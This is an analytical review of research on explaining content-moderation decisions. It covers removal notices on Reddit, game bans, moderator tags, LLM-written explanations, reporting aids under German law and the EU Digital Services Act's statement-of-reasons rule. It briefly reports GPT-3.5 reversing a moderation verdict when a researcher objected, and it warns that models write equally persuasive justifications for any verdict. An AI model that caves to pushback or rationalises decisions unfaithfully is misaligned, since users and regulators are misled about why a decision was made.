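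The paper's total of 61,261 communities is exactly the sum of the numbers for the three kinds of sender (51,738 + 7,964 + 1,559). The same is true of its 9.3 million users. The totals seem likely to count some communities and users more than once. If they don't, no community appears under two kinds of sender, and every comparison between bots and people is also a comparison between different communities.

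Finally, Zhou and colleagues classified the senders by username. An account counted as a bot if its name contained "bot" or "auto", as a modteam account if it contained "modteam", and otherwise as a person. This method would misclassify a bot with an ordinary name, or a human moderator whose name happened to contain "auto". The researchers acknowledge this problem and say their data can't establish what caused the differences. Bots may have a true advantage, but these comparisons are weak evidence for it.

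### When longer explanations backfire

Zhou and colleagues also estimated how each of 32 style features in the messages related to users' reactions. They built the features by combining counts from a program that counts kinds of words. The table shows the slopes for resistance, where a positive number means that more of the feature went with more resistance.

| Feature of the message | Account issues | Harmful or illegal content |
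|---|---|---|
| Length and elaboration | +0.19 | +0.90 |
| Numbers about the community | +0.34 | +1.14 |
| Direct, positive address ("you") | +0.31 | +0.71 |
| Emphatic, helpful exclamations | −0.32 | −1.05 |

The appendix describes these models as logistic regressions, so a slope of 0.90 multiplies the odds of resistance by e^0.90, or about 2.5, for each unit of the feature. Average resistance after harmful content was 0.097, and from that average, a message one unit longer and more elaborate would be associated with resistance of about 0.21. For account issues, the same change would multiply the odds by only 1.2.

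The researchers call this an "irony of effort". They suggest that a long justification signals that the matter is serious, and that people then push back because they feel their freedom is threatened. Longer messages could also be a result of worse behaviour rather than a cause of it. Moderators probably write more to people who have done something worse or have already ignored two shorter messages, and such people are likely to break the rules again whatever the message says.

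Giving reasons is also different from writing a longer message. Messages with more words about causes and insight were associated with less resistance overall (−0.226). Connecting words such as "and" or "but" were associated with more resistance for account issues but less for formatting problems. This may be because a user can fix a badly formatted title once someone explains what is wrong with it, but can't make an account older.

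Most of these differences between violations are uncertain. The researchers tested 480 of them (32 features × 5 comparisons with account issues × 3 reactions), and 33 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, about 24 would come out significant by chance alone at the usual threshold.

The result for long messages about harmful content is one of the shakier survivors. Its uncorrected p-value is 0.009. Under the usual method for this kind of correction, if 33 of 480 results survive together, none of them can have a p-value above

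33 ÷ 480 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0034

The researchers therefore probably corrected for multiple tests in smaller batches, which is more lenient. Two related results are stronger, with p-values below 0.001. Long messages were associated with more resistance after low-quality posts, and numbers about the community were associated with more resistance after harmful posts.

A platform that plans to have a language model write its removal notices should test short versions first. Models tend to write more than people do, and a detailed notice that raters like might only annoy the user who receives it.

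### Does it matter who decided?

Apart from the Zhou study, there is little sign that users care much whether a person or a machine removed their post. In the survey by Jhaver and colleagues, about half of the people who got an explanation thought it came from a bot, 20% thought a human wrote it, and the rest weren't sure. What they believed was not significantly related to how fair they found the removal or whether they expected to post again.

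That evidence is weaker than it seems, because the paper gives a single coefficient for the three answers. The researchers apparently treated human, bot and unsure as steps on one scale, which could hide a difference between human and bot. They also point out that moderators often paste ready-made text, so explanations from people and bots can look the same. But the 32-million-post study also found that human moderators' explanations were not significantly better than bots' at preventing later removals.

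In an experiment with 478 participants, Wang and co-authors (not the group behind the GPT-3 survey) told participants that an AI, a human, or both together had removed hate speech, and either included an explanation or left it out. Participants trusted and accepted the decisions about equally, whichever they were told had made them.

The one exception was that, when given an explanation, people found joint decisions by humans and AI more trustworthy than decisions by humans alone, which made them more willing to accept the removal. The effect appeared only when the hate speech targeted Muslims, not when it targeted gay people. Because the study compared several combinations of decision-maker, explanation and target, an isolated effect could easily be chance. It would need to be replicated before a platform added "reviewed by our team and AI" to its notices.

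Giving users a way to respond may matter more than who made the decision. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Maria Molina and S. Shyam Sundar, which found that letting users give feedback to the moderation system increased their sense of control. It also found that trust depends on what people associate with the source. People who think machines are impartial may welcome an automated decision, but those who think machines don't understand jokes may resent it, so the average effect of automation across both groups could easily be near zero.

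These results seem to conflict with the finding that readers agree more with moral justifications they think a person wrote. But those readers were judging an argument, and a notice about a two-day-old account contains hardly any argument, so it may not matter who wrote it. It might matter more for posts like the one about pensioners, whose author could reasonably want a person to have read the post.

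### Six ways to explain a game ban

If the sender matters little, the content of the explanation might matter more. *Explainable Moderation in Multiplayer Games* (Holland, Sparrow and colleagues, 2026) tested six explanations of an automated temporary ban for toxic behaviour. In an earlier outline of the project, Holland (2025) planned to show each adult player fictional ban notices with different kinds of explanation and ask how fair they seemed. The outline includes a real penalty notice from League of Legends as an example of current practice.

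Some of the explanations used methods from explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable. These had only minor benefits over the best explanation that games already use. Showing players evidence of what they had done to earn the ban did improve their sense of fairness and their emotional response.

This fits the Reddit survey, in which explanations helped most when they gave people new information. "You broke our rule on harassment" is little help to a player who doesn't remember harassing anyone. Showing them the offending message at least lets them see what the system flagged. This may help more in a game, where people type a lot and forget most of it, than on a forum, where the author of a removed post usually knows which post it was. For the pensioner post, the equivalent would be to point to the second sentence.

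The participants hadn't really lost access to a game, so this experiment shares a weakness with surveys of raters. A player angry about a real ban might dispute the evidence instead of accepting it.

### The missing trial

There seems to be no published randomised trial that compares model-written with human-written removal notices among people whose own posts were removed. The studies of actual removals don't make this comparison either. Automod sends text that moderators wrote in advance, and human moderators often use saved messages too. Zhou and colleagues don't separate out any notices written by language models, even though their data run to the end of 2025. When these studies find that "bot" explanations work at least as well as human ones, they are mostly comparing templates that were all written by people.

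The nearest comparison uses programs in place of human users. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) tests a fixed warning against messages that a language model writes for each user. The fixed warning tells the user that a post contained offensive language and asks them to avoid this in future. The model has to identify what the user did wrong and use "empathy and kindness" to persuade them to stop.

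The simulated users were also language models, and without explicit permission to swear and insult people, they triggered moderation only 0.03% of the time. Unlike a human user, a model that is rude because its instructions allow it has no pride to hurt and has not invested time in its post. Its response to a kind message may mostly reflect how such conversations usually go in its training data.

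We also can't learn from raters' scores whether an explanation helps people accept a removal, because raters lose nothing when a post disappears. In the Reddit survey, people who had spent longer on their post found its removal less fair, and 73% hadn't expected it. Raters also can't check an explanation against what the writer meant. If the pensioner post is removed with a notice that its writer wants to take away old people's rights, a rater may find the explanation perceptive, but the writer, who was annoyed about being late for work, will find it insulting.

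Ratings also measure the wrong outcome. A platform wants to know whether people come back and follow the rules, and an explanation can improve opinions without changing that. Longer explanations might even get higher ratings while making people less likely to return or comply, if raters like the detail but recipients resent it.

A proper trial wouldn't be hard for a large platform. After a removal, the site would randomly send either a template, a sentence from a moderator or a sentence of similar length from a model. It would separately vary whether the notice names a person or a machine as the decision-maker, because the effect of the label could otherwise pass for an effect of the writing. If 20% of people normally have another post removed within a month, detecting a fall to 18% would take about 6,000 people per version:

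7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,000

where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance threshold. Moderators' personal accounts sent more than a million notices in the data that Zhou and colleagues used, so there would be enough removals. The platform should also have people who don't know which notice each author received read a sample of the later posts. Otherwise, a notice that teaches people to avoid the filter would look like one that teaches them the rule.

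## Which explanations help moderators and people who report posts?

Moderators read an explanation before making a decision, so it is useful if it makes that decision faster or more accurate. Labelling a few words in the post seems to help them more than showing the text of the rule. For people reporting illegal posts, arguments for and against applying each of several laws protect better against wrong advice than a single recommendation. Each of these findings rests mainly on one experiment.

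### Tags on the post, or the text of the rule

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, none of them new to the job. Each moderator judged whether 2,400 posts broke the platform's policy, with 800 posts in each of three formats. The first format showed only the post, the second added the rule the post supposedly broke (a "generic explanation"), and the third marked words in the post and tagged each with its role (a "structured explanation").

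For "immigrants are parasites", the generic explanation would be a policy passage about dehumanising comparisons. The structured explanation, a highlighted rationale with a label on each highlight, would tag "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as the dehumanising comparison.

Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. Tags cut this by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, but the text of the rule made almost no difference (0.02 seconds). Over 300 posts, tags would save just under seven minutes out of an hour and a half.

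Nine of the 25 moderators got significantly faster with tags, 13 didn't change significantly, and three got slower. All three had started with the tagged posts, and one later admitted to ignoring the tags. The posts came from a public dataset and differed in slang and topic from what Snapchat's moderators usually see, so Calabrese and colleagues suspect that everyone needed time to adjust at the start. The three slower results are therefore weak evidence that tags slow anyone down. The average saving is well supported for these 25 people but less certain for other moderators than its tiny p-value suggests, because the statistical model assumed that tags affect every moderator equally.

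Neither kind of explanation significantly changed moderators' accuracy. Overall accuracy is an insensitive measure here, because 90% of the posts broke the policy and a moderator who always pressed "violation" would have scored 90%. The best moderator scored 92% without explanations. But the researchers also looked separately at the harmless posts and at the posts with wrong explanations, and found no significant change in either group.

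Calabrese and colleagues took the tags from human annotators because the best available model for this kind of tagging scored only 53 out of 100. They then added errors on purpose. One post in ten was harmless but had tags that made it look like a violation, and another one in ten was a real violation with the wrong words tagged. The time saving therefore applies to tags that are right about 80% of the time.

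In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags. Most (80%) had looked at the rule text only when in doubt, and 12% had ignored it, which makes sense for people who know the rules by heart. Tags at least show them where to look, but the moderators stressed that they still had to read the whole post for context.

The moderators also said that slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context make them unsure in their normal work. A sentence can explain these things in a way that a tag doesn't, as when ChatGPT mentioned that Identity Evropa is a white supremacist group. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free-text explanations for complex posts, which they expect to improve accuracy but not speed. They didn't test this, so their experiment shows that tags work better than a pasted rule, but not whether tags work better than a good sentence written about the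 post.

### Crowdworkers with tags

A larger follow-up found nearly the opposite pattern. In *Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025), 100 people judged whether posts from the Implicit Hate Corpus were hateful. They were recruited from Clickworker, a marketplace for small paid tasks, though the paper calls them moderators. The tags they saw came from a small model trained on GPT-4o's tagging. Intent tags marked phrases as, for example, a threat or derogation, and group tags marked mentions of social groups. Some people saw random tags as a control.

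| What people saw | Accuracy | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 67% | 27 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 40 |
| Model's confidence | 71% | 32 |
| Random confidence | 67% | 34 |

Intent tags made people more accurate but six seconds slower per decision. They may have spent some of that time rating how useful the tags were, which people without tags didn't have to do. Even if they spent all of it thinking, the gain in accuracy seems worth the extra time. At these speeds, someone with intent tags would make about 85 correct and 23 wrong decisions in an hour, compared with 89 correct and 44 wrong without tags.

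Professionals may have gained speed instead of accuracy because they already knew what to look for. An intent tag such as "derogation" nearly amounts to labeling the post hateful, so people could do well by answering "hateful" whenever they saw one. Group tags don't suggest an answer this way, and they barely helped. Carvallo and colleagues don't report how accurate people would have been if they had just followed the intent tags, so we can't tell how much the tags improved anyone's own judgment.

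The selection of posts may have helped too. Five senior moderators picked posts from an already tagged version of the dataset, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed. Ambiguous posts, where moderators most need help, were therefore less likely to be included.

### A model that explains what it fails to notice

A model can write a good free-text explanation for a decision it got wrong, a problem that tags share only in part. In an early example, *LLM-Mod*, Kolla, Salunkhe and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the rules of several Reddit communities and asked whether posts broke them. It approved 554 of 600 acceptable posts (92.3%) but caught only 62 of 144 violations (43.1%). Its overall accuracy was 83%, compared with 81% for approving every post.

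GPT-3.5 did best when certain words signaled that a post broke a rule. For example, one history community bans hypothetical questions, and GPT-3.5 caught posts with the words "what if". It did badly when it had to work out whose opinion a post expressed. On r/changemyview, people must actually hold the view they post. One person wrote that a friend considers running the best exercise, but that they themselves had got more from lifting weights. GPT-3.5 approved the post because it "adequately explains the reasoning behind the user's view", although the view was the friend's.

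GPT-3.5 usually set out its answers under the headings "Judgment" and "Justification", whether they were right or wrong, so a wrong explanation could look as tidy as a correct one. When the researchers told it that a post broke a particular rule, it could consistently point to the offending part and explain the problem. It was much better at explaining violations than at finding them, so a moderator couldn't have used the quality of its explanations to judge how well it found violations.

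The finding suggests that in hard cases it would be sensible for a moderator to decide and a model to draft the reason, although current models would surely catch more violations. Using the model as a second opinion would be riskier. In one test, GPT-3.5 flagged a joke about working "8 hours gay" instead of "8 hours straight", then reversed its verdict when a researcher objected that the joke didn't discriminate against anyone. The researcher was probably right, but a model that changes its verdict this easily won't stop a moderator who is wrong.

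### Explanations filled in from a log

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, tried to base each explanation on how their system reached its decision. The system uses several small models, each trained on either one of seven Reddit communities or one of five kinds of violation. For each comment, it weights the models by relevance and combines their votes. It logs the votes and confidence levels, and GPT-4o turns the log into a short note for a moderator.

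The paper's sample note recommends a review because of "Low Consensus". It lists the most relevant model ("Civility and Respect", weight 0.35), a count of two out of five models, and a decision to remove with a confidence of 0.58. It also quotes two suspicious passages from the comment, "go back to your country" and "lmao".

Goyal and colleagues checked 120 notes by hand, four from each of 30 communities, and report 100% reliability. Even with no errors in 120 notes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.5% (3 ÷ 120, a standard rule of thumb). The bigger limitation is that they checked only whether the notes matched the log. GPT-4o was given the log, so the check mostly tested whether it copied the log accurately.

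The log records how each model voted but not why, because the small models output only "True" or "False". GPT-4o picks the suspicious passages afterwards, instructed to find text that "likely led to the moderation outcome". These passages are guesses, and one of them, "lmao", isn't very convincing. The note can therefore be accurate about the vote but wrong about which words led to it. The researchers could easily test this by deleting those words and running the vote again.

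A perfect match with the log also doesn't make the decision right. In one version with the five violation models, the system caught 80% of the comments that moderators had removed, but only 53% of the comments it flagged were ones they had removed. Half of the test comments were removed ones, so these figures imply that it also flagged about 71% of the acceptable comments (0.80 × 0.47 ÷ 0.53). Goyal and colleagues cite an estimate that 6–7% of real comments break the rules. At 6%, the share of flags that are correct would be

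(0.06 × 0.80) ÷ (0.06 × 0.80 + 0.94 × 0.71) ≈ 0.07

or about one in 15. The versions trained on communities were more precise, but by the same arithmetic only about one flag in ten would be correct. Most of the removal notes would then be accurate accounts of mistaken votes. Goyal and colleagues do recommend the violation models only for sorting comments that a human will review.

Showing disagreement could still be useful if it tells moderators when to be careful. Nobody has tested this with moderators, and one result from Carvallo and colleagues is discouraging. Their crowdworkers apparently couldn't tell the model's real confidence scores from random ones, rating the real scores 3.08 out of 5 and the random scores 3.12.

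### One law, or arguments for several

People who report posts usually know less than moderators do, and the forms can be daunting. Facebook's form for reporting illegal content in Germany requires them to choose one of more than 20 legal provisions, including incitement to hatred, breach of the public peace and "treasonous forgery".

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, built a copy of this process and tested it on 450 people living in Germany. Each person went through a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal. One pair of illegal posts called foreigners "parasites" and refugees "an infestation", and another pair offered prescription drugs for sale. To report a post, people chose a provision, explained why it applied, and picked what the platform should do.

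A third of the participants had no help. Another third saw one recommended provision, already highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both assisted groups, the advice was right for one of the illegal posts and wrong for the other. The table shows how often people chose the correct provision.

| Kind of advice | When it was right | When it was wrong |
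|---|---|---|
| One recommended provision | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When the advice was wrong, the two-sided arguments did better than the single recommendation by 28 points, a statistically significant difference. When the advice was right, the single recommendation was 4.7 points ahead. That difference wasn't significant, but the researchers couldn't establish that the two were equally good either. The single recommendation was also somewhat faster when it was right, with a median of 204 seconds compared with 236, but this difference was borderline (p = 0.064 in the main analysis and 0.0498 in a one-tailed check).

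As with the fact-checking explanations, the better design depends on how often the advice is right (*p*). Accuracy is equal when

0.867*p* + 0.460(1 − *p*) = 0.820*p* + 0.740(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≈ 0.86. Below that, arguments on both sides are better. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the corresponding figure was only 60%, mainly because seeing both sides cost people more accuracy when the model was right. The cost in the German experiment is uncertain, and could be anywhere from nothing to about 13 points. A cost of 13 points would lower the break-even point from 86% to 68%.

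Sekwenz and colleagues don't report how accurately the 150 people in the unaided group chose provisions. Without that figure, we can't tell whether either kind of advice is better than none. If unaided people chose correctly 80% of the time, people would do only two percentage points better with correct two-sided advice and six points worse with wrong two-sided advice.

The arguments may not account for all of the 28 points. The single recommendation was already highlighted, while people given two-sided arguments had to choose for themselves. Highlighting alone can have a strong effect, as it did on the crowdworkers who tagged conversations with GPT-4's suggestions. Many provisions in the two-sided version also had only weak or placeholder arguments, which could have helped people narrow a long list to a few serious candidates. An experiment that showed the same recommendation without highlighting,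 or the same arguments with one provision highlighted, would help separate these explanations.

However, the test put the two-sided version at a disadvantage in one respect. When its advice was wrong, it wasn't balanced, because the researchers gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments than its competitors, but most people still chose correctly.

### Why near misses mislead

The wrong advice was either a near miss, too broad or irrelevant. For the post about refugees, the right provision is incitement to hatred. A near miss would cite public incitement to crime, a closely related offence. Advice that is too broad would cite insult, and irrelevant advice would cite forgery of data.

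We can estimate how people did with each kind from the paper's odds ratios. (The odds are the share of people who were right divided by the share who were wrong.) Among people with a single recommendation, the odds of a correct choice were 2.71 times as high with advice that was too broad as with a near miss, and 10.34 times as high with irrelevant advice. In total, 69 of the 150 were right. If the odds with a near miss are *o*, then

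52*o* ÷ (1 + *o*) + 54(2.71*o*) ÷ (1 + 2.71*o*) + 44(10.34*o*) ÷ (1 + 10.34*o*) = 69

where 52, 54 and 44 are the numbers of people who got each kind of wrong advice. This gives *o* ≈ 0.295, or 23% correct. The paper's other odds ratios then give the figures for two-sided arguments.

| Kind of wrong advice | One recommendation | Arguments on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 23% | 76% |
| Too broad | 44% | 78% |
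| Irrelevant | 75% | 70% |

These estimates don't include the paper's adjustment for differences between the legal cases, but they should be close. They imply that people with two-sided arguments were right 75% of the time overall, and the actual figure was 74%.

A near miss is probably so misleading because most of its rationale is true. "Get them out" sounds like a call to action, so a reader who checks the rationale for "incitement to crime" against the post will find that it fits. The recommendation is wrong because of a legal distinction that few people know. If the recommendation is forgery of data, people can tell from the name alone that it is wrong. Two-sided arguments may help with near misses because they also present the case for the right provision, which lets people compare the two. This is a guess, since Sekwenz and colleagues logged how people used the interface but don't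 report how they used the arguments.

For irrelevant advice, the odds ratio in Sekwenz and colleagues' model is 10.96 × 0.07 ≈ 0.77, which slightly favours the single recommendation, although they write that two-sided arguments had an advantage with all three kinds of error. The roughly tenfold increase in the odds that the paper reports applies only to near misses. Across all wrong advice, the odds were about 3.3 times as high.

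Near misses may matter more as models improve. A better model will rarely suggest forgery for a hateful post, so a larger share of its errors will be plausible. That would make a single recommendation riskier than expected from the model's overall accuracy.

### What two-sided arguments didn't fix

People who saw arguments on both sides chose better provisions but didn't write better reasons. Two trained annotators rated everyone's written reasons from 1 to 5 on coverage of legal elements, proportionality, depth of reasoning, and overall quality. The three groups' ratings didn't differ reliably on any of these.

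People given a single recommendation scored slightly higher than the unaided group on all four ratings, although the abstract states that a single recommendation doesn't improve the quality of people's reasons and "can degrade" it compared with unaided reporting. The recommendation improved overall quality by an estimated 0.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 points worse to 0.39 points better. So there is no evidence of harm, and any harm to overall quality is probably tiny.

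The form may be one reason that nothing helped. It required everyone to mark the legal elements and cite evidence from the post, which could have raised all three groups to a similar level. Sekwenz and colleagues also argue that comparing arguments helps people choose a provision but doesn't teach them to write a case for it. They suggest prompts that point out what is missing from a draft without writing the legal argument for the user. For the pensioner post, such a prompt might be "Which words apply to all older people?"

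Two-sided arguments also didn't make people more lenient. When the wrong advice was too broad, 92% of people shown two-sided arguments asked for a severe measure, such as removing the post or suspending the account, compared with 81% of people shown a single recommendation, though the difference wasn't significant. The paper calls this "over-removal", but all the posts were illegal, and removing a post that incites hatred isn't obviously excessive. Testing whether advice makes people too harsh would require lawful posts that look illegal.

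The study's ten harmless posts can't be used to answer that question either, because the researchers excluded anyone who had reported one of them. They excluded 39 people in total, either for this reason or for technical problems. Before launching a reporting tool, a platform would want to know whether it leads to more reports of lawful posts, which could easily happen if the tool makes people more confident.

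### Counterarguments for people who write notes

Some people who object to a post write a public note about it instead of reporting it. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) tested whether a model could help these writers. They asked 893 Americans to write a short note, in the style of X's Community Notes, about a political post. GPT-4 then argued against the note, supported it, or only rephrased it, and the writers revised their notes. Another 1,354 people, half Democrats and half Republicans, rated the helpfulness of the original and revised notes.

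Mohammadi and Yasseri report that notes improved more when writers took up the feedback, and that uptake mattered most for counterarguments. They measured uptake by how similar the revised note was to the feedback, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Writers who got counterarguments had lower uptake than the others, averaging about 0.77.

Counterarguments look much worse in the supplementary tables. On average, the odds of a better outcome were lower after a counterargument than after a plain rephrasing, by about 47% according to Democratic raters (a log-odds difference of −0.644) and about 28% according to Republican raters (−0.332). Both differences are significant.

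The claim about uptake doesn't rescue the result either. Improvement did rise most steeply with uptake in the counterargument group, but that group started from a lower level. At equal uptake, the estimated log-odds advantage of a counterargument over a rephrasing is

−1.210 + 1.070 × uptake (Democratic raters)

−1.944 + 2.282 × uptake (Republican raters)

This is negative for Democratic raters even at the maximum uptake of 1, and becomes positive for Republican raters only above an uptake of 0.85, which most writers in that group didn't reach. The differences in steepness weren't significant (p = 0.53 and 0.17).

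Writers also chose how much feedback to use, and careful writers may both use more of it and write better notes. Since everyone got some kind of feedback, the experiment can't show how much notes would have improved if people had been given seven more minutes to revise without any.

Counterarguments seem to have done worse than rephrasing, at least in the raters' judgment. This makes sense because a writer can paste in a rephrased note almost unchanged, while using a counterargument takes more work. It also fits the reporting experiment, in which arguments on both sides improved people's choices from a list but not their writing. Counterarguments might still have made the notes more accurate, but Mohammadi and Yasseri didn't check this.

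## Is a persuasive explanation enough where reasons are owed?

A persuasive explanation isn't enough in the European Union, where people whose posts are removed have a legal right to specific information. A notice can persuade its reader without including any of that information.

The right comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. In the text from the Council of the EU (2022), Article 17 obliges platforms to send a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they remove or demote a post, cut off payments for it, or suspend an account, because the content is illegal or breaks their rules. The statement has to cover:

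- what the platform did and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries
- the facts and circumstances it relied on, including, where relevant, whether it acted on a report of illegal content
- any use of automation in finding the post or deciding about it
- the law or platform rule it relied on, and why the post breaks it
- how to challenge the decision.

The explanation also has to be specific enough for the author to use those ways of challenging the decision. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the purpose of such explanations as helping users understand decisions and potentially challenge them. An explanation can do this whether or not the author agrees with it.

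Language models may write these statements. In *Fair Moderation Process*, a commentary on the Act, Husovec (2024) notes that nothing in Article 17 prohibits automated statements, and expects larger platforms to be more likely to automate them. Reddit's AI-suggested removal reasons are already close to automated statements.

The neighbour who reported the pensioner post has a weaker claim to reasons. Article 16 requires platforms to tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge it, but it doesn't mention reasons. Husovec argues for reading it in line with Article 17, because people can't appeal properly without knowing the grounds.

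### Two notices about the pensioner post

Suppose the town forum belongs to a company large enough for the whole Act to apply. (Small firms owe authors a statement of reasons too, but don't have to run the complaints system described below.) A model writes this to the author:

> Thank you for being part of our community. We know how frustrating slow traffic can be, and we're sure you meant no harm. But many of our older members read these threads, and remarks like this can make them feel unwelcome. We've decided your post isn't right for the forum. We'd love to hear your ideas on road safety another time.

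Raters would probably like this explanation, because it is considerate and the worry about older members is a sensible reason to remove a post. But the author can't tell from it which rule the post broke, which words broke it, whether a program decided, how to complain, or even whether the forum deleted the post or only hid it.

Here is a duller notice:

> We permanently deleted your post of 3 March in all countries. A member had reported it. A program classified it as breaking rule 4 and deleted it, and no person reviewed it first. Rule 4 bars posts that demean people for their age, race, religion or sex. "They should all hand in their licences at seventy" presents everyone over seventy as unfit to drive because of their age. You can complain free of charge until 3 September through the link below. You can also go to a certified dispute body or to court.

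This notice passes, as far as a reader can judge. The author may disagree with all of it, but now has something to argue against, for instance by replying that a proposal about driving licences doesn't demean anyone. That reply might succeed, since a notice can be complete even when the decision it explains is wrong.

The notice could also be untrue. Article 17 refers to the facts "relied on in taking the decision", and uses "relied on" again for the legal ground and the platform's rule. On a plain reading, the law requires something close to faithfulness. If the program deleted the post because it contained the word "pensioner", the sentence about licences would give a good reason, but not the one relied on. A regulator couldn't detect this from the notice and would have to test the program.

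### Facebook's section 3.2

Many real statements seem to fail in a simpler way. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group, told the Irish regulator in its *Complaint against Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2025) that Facebook's statements never address the individual case. Its evidence comes from a public database to which platforms must submit their statements, without personal data. Facebook always cited section 3.2 of its terms, which covers anything "unlawful, misleading, discriminatory, or fraudulent" and also includes the company's other policies. In the field for explaining why the content broke the terms, Facebook wrote only that the content broke them.

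This is one side's account, and the database entries may not match the messages users received word for word. If they do match, the group has a strong case, because Article 17 requires a platform both to cite the rule and to explain why the content breaks it.

The European Commission has since pressed Meta on appeals. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users challenge decisions effectively. Users apparently couldn't add explanations or evidence to an appeal, according to PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act transparency*. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that Meta has now made binding commitments that, within four months, it will give users a text box and let them attach up to three files. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) considers the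 changes superficial and says unjustified account bans remain an unsolved problem. The text box is also less useful to users who know only that their post broke section 3.2.

### Explaining a removal without seeing the post

A language model might make such a bare statement more useful. In *LLMs to the Rescue*, Aspromonte, Ferraris and colleagues (2024) built a system to do this and collected 7,000 statements from the EU database: 3,000 from Booking.com and 2,000 each from LinkedIn and Reddit.

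The system splits the platform's terms and guidelines into paragraphs. For each statement, it picks the two paragraphs closest in meaning and the two that best match the statement's keywords, and drops duplicates. A language model in the role of "Refiner" then removes irrelevant text, and one in the role of "Explainer" writes an explanation from what is left. Each run used either GPT-4o-mini or Mistral-7B for both roles.

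Three experts rated the results on a scale of 1 to 5. Across platforms and models, the Explainer's averages ranged from 4.62 to 5.0 for readability and from 3.8 to 4.73 for accuracy. The Refiner's highest average for accuracy was lower (its range was 3.75 to 4.28), and Aspromonte and colleagues suspect that the Refiner removes text the explanation needs.

The ratings rest on at most 42 statements, far fewer than 7,000. Statements in the same category were nearly identical, so the researchers chose one for each of the 14 categories on each of the three platforms. They write that they designed the evaluation for statistical significance, but they report no significance test.

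"Accuracy" here meant keeping the relevant content of the terms. It couldn't mean being right about the post, because the database doesn't include the posts and the system wasn't given them. The paper's sample output, for a Reddit user, cites the rule on sharing intimate images without consent. It lists examples of what Reddit may remove under that rule, including deepfakes, leaked images and "creepshots", but leaves the user to guess which of these they are accused of posting.

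That is still an improvement on "section 3.2", and the researchers acknowledge the limitation. But the text lacks the facts of the case and the reason this particular content broke the rule, so it could not serve as a statement of reasons by itself, even though it was readable and experts rated it highly. If a platform also gave the model the post, the model could connect the post to the rule, but that connection might have played no part in the decision.

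### Tao Huang's case for models as explainers

Some scholars see writing reasons as one of the best uses for a language model in moderation. Tao Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM* (not the Huang who tested ChatGPT on hateful tweets), thinks researchers have concentrated too much on whether models decide correctly. Platforms exercise power over what people can say, and Huang asks what would make that power legitimate, meaning justified and worthy of acceptance. The part of the argument that concerns explanations goes roughly like this:

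1. In hard cases, accuracy can't settle whether a decision is legitimate, because people reasonably disagree about which decision is correct.
2. A well-reasoned justification can make such a decision legitimate, along with a fair chance for users to take part.
3. Language models write good justifications.
4. So their main value lies in helping to justify decisions, and much less in making more of them correct.

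The first premise is true of some hard cases. Facebook once removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack, then restored it. The rule against child nudity conflicted with the picture's historical importance, and we can't use an accuracy score to decide which should take priority. But Huang also counts cases as hard when the moderator lacks context. One example is "William is such a Cheesehead", which is affectionate if William supports the Green Bay Packers, though a Dutch reader may take it as a wartime slur. There is probably a right answer once the moderator finds out about William, and a moderator who guesses wrong can't make up for it with a good justification.

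For the second premise, Huang cites the survey in which Reddit users rated explained removals as fairer. This is evidence that explanations help people accept decisions, but a bad reason might also do that without justifying the decision. Huang partly anticipates this objection by requiring a justification to deal properly with the facts, the rules, the context and the user's concerns.

The third premise is the weakest. Huang cites the finding that readers rated GPT-3's explanations of hateful tweets as fluent, persuasive and sound. But GPT-3 generated arguments for both verdicts on every tweet, and they swayed readers in both directions. An explanation does little to justify a verdict if the model could have written one about as good for the opposite verdict. The premise is also stronger than Huang's own ratings support. In a table comparing kinds of moderators on hard cases, Huang rates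 language models "medium" for justification, the same as ordinary human moderators, and experts "superior".

The conclusion should therefore be narrower. Explanation is only one of four uses that Huang recommends, alongside sorting hard cases from easy ones, giving moderators background information, and helping users take part. Huang rates models "high" for the last, so by these ratings their best contribution to hard cases is letting users ask questions and object. The argument against using models on easy cases was mostly about cost and speed, and it is weaker since Reddit began offering a language model for everyday rule enforcement.

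### Reasons written after the verdict

In Huang's proposed workflow, a moderator decides a hard case and a model then helps write the justification. This saves the moderator time, but it can make an arbitrary decision look reasoned. Suppose a tired moderator removes the pensioner post more or less at random. The model would justify the removal by writing about sweeping generalisations, but it would have written just as fluently about road policy if it had been told that the verdict was "keep".

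When moderators write their own reasons, a good one is some evidence that they thought about the case. Say they manage a good reason for 90% of their considered decisions and 30% of their arbitrary ones. A good reason is then three times as likely after a considered decision:

0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3

If a model can write a persuasive explanation for 98% of correct decisions and 98% of incorrect ones, the persuasiveness of an explanation doesn't help a reader judge whether the decision was correct. Moderators who leave the explanation to a model also lose a chance to notice a mistake, because people sometimes change their minds when they try to write down their reasons for a decision and find that they can't.

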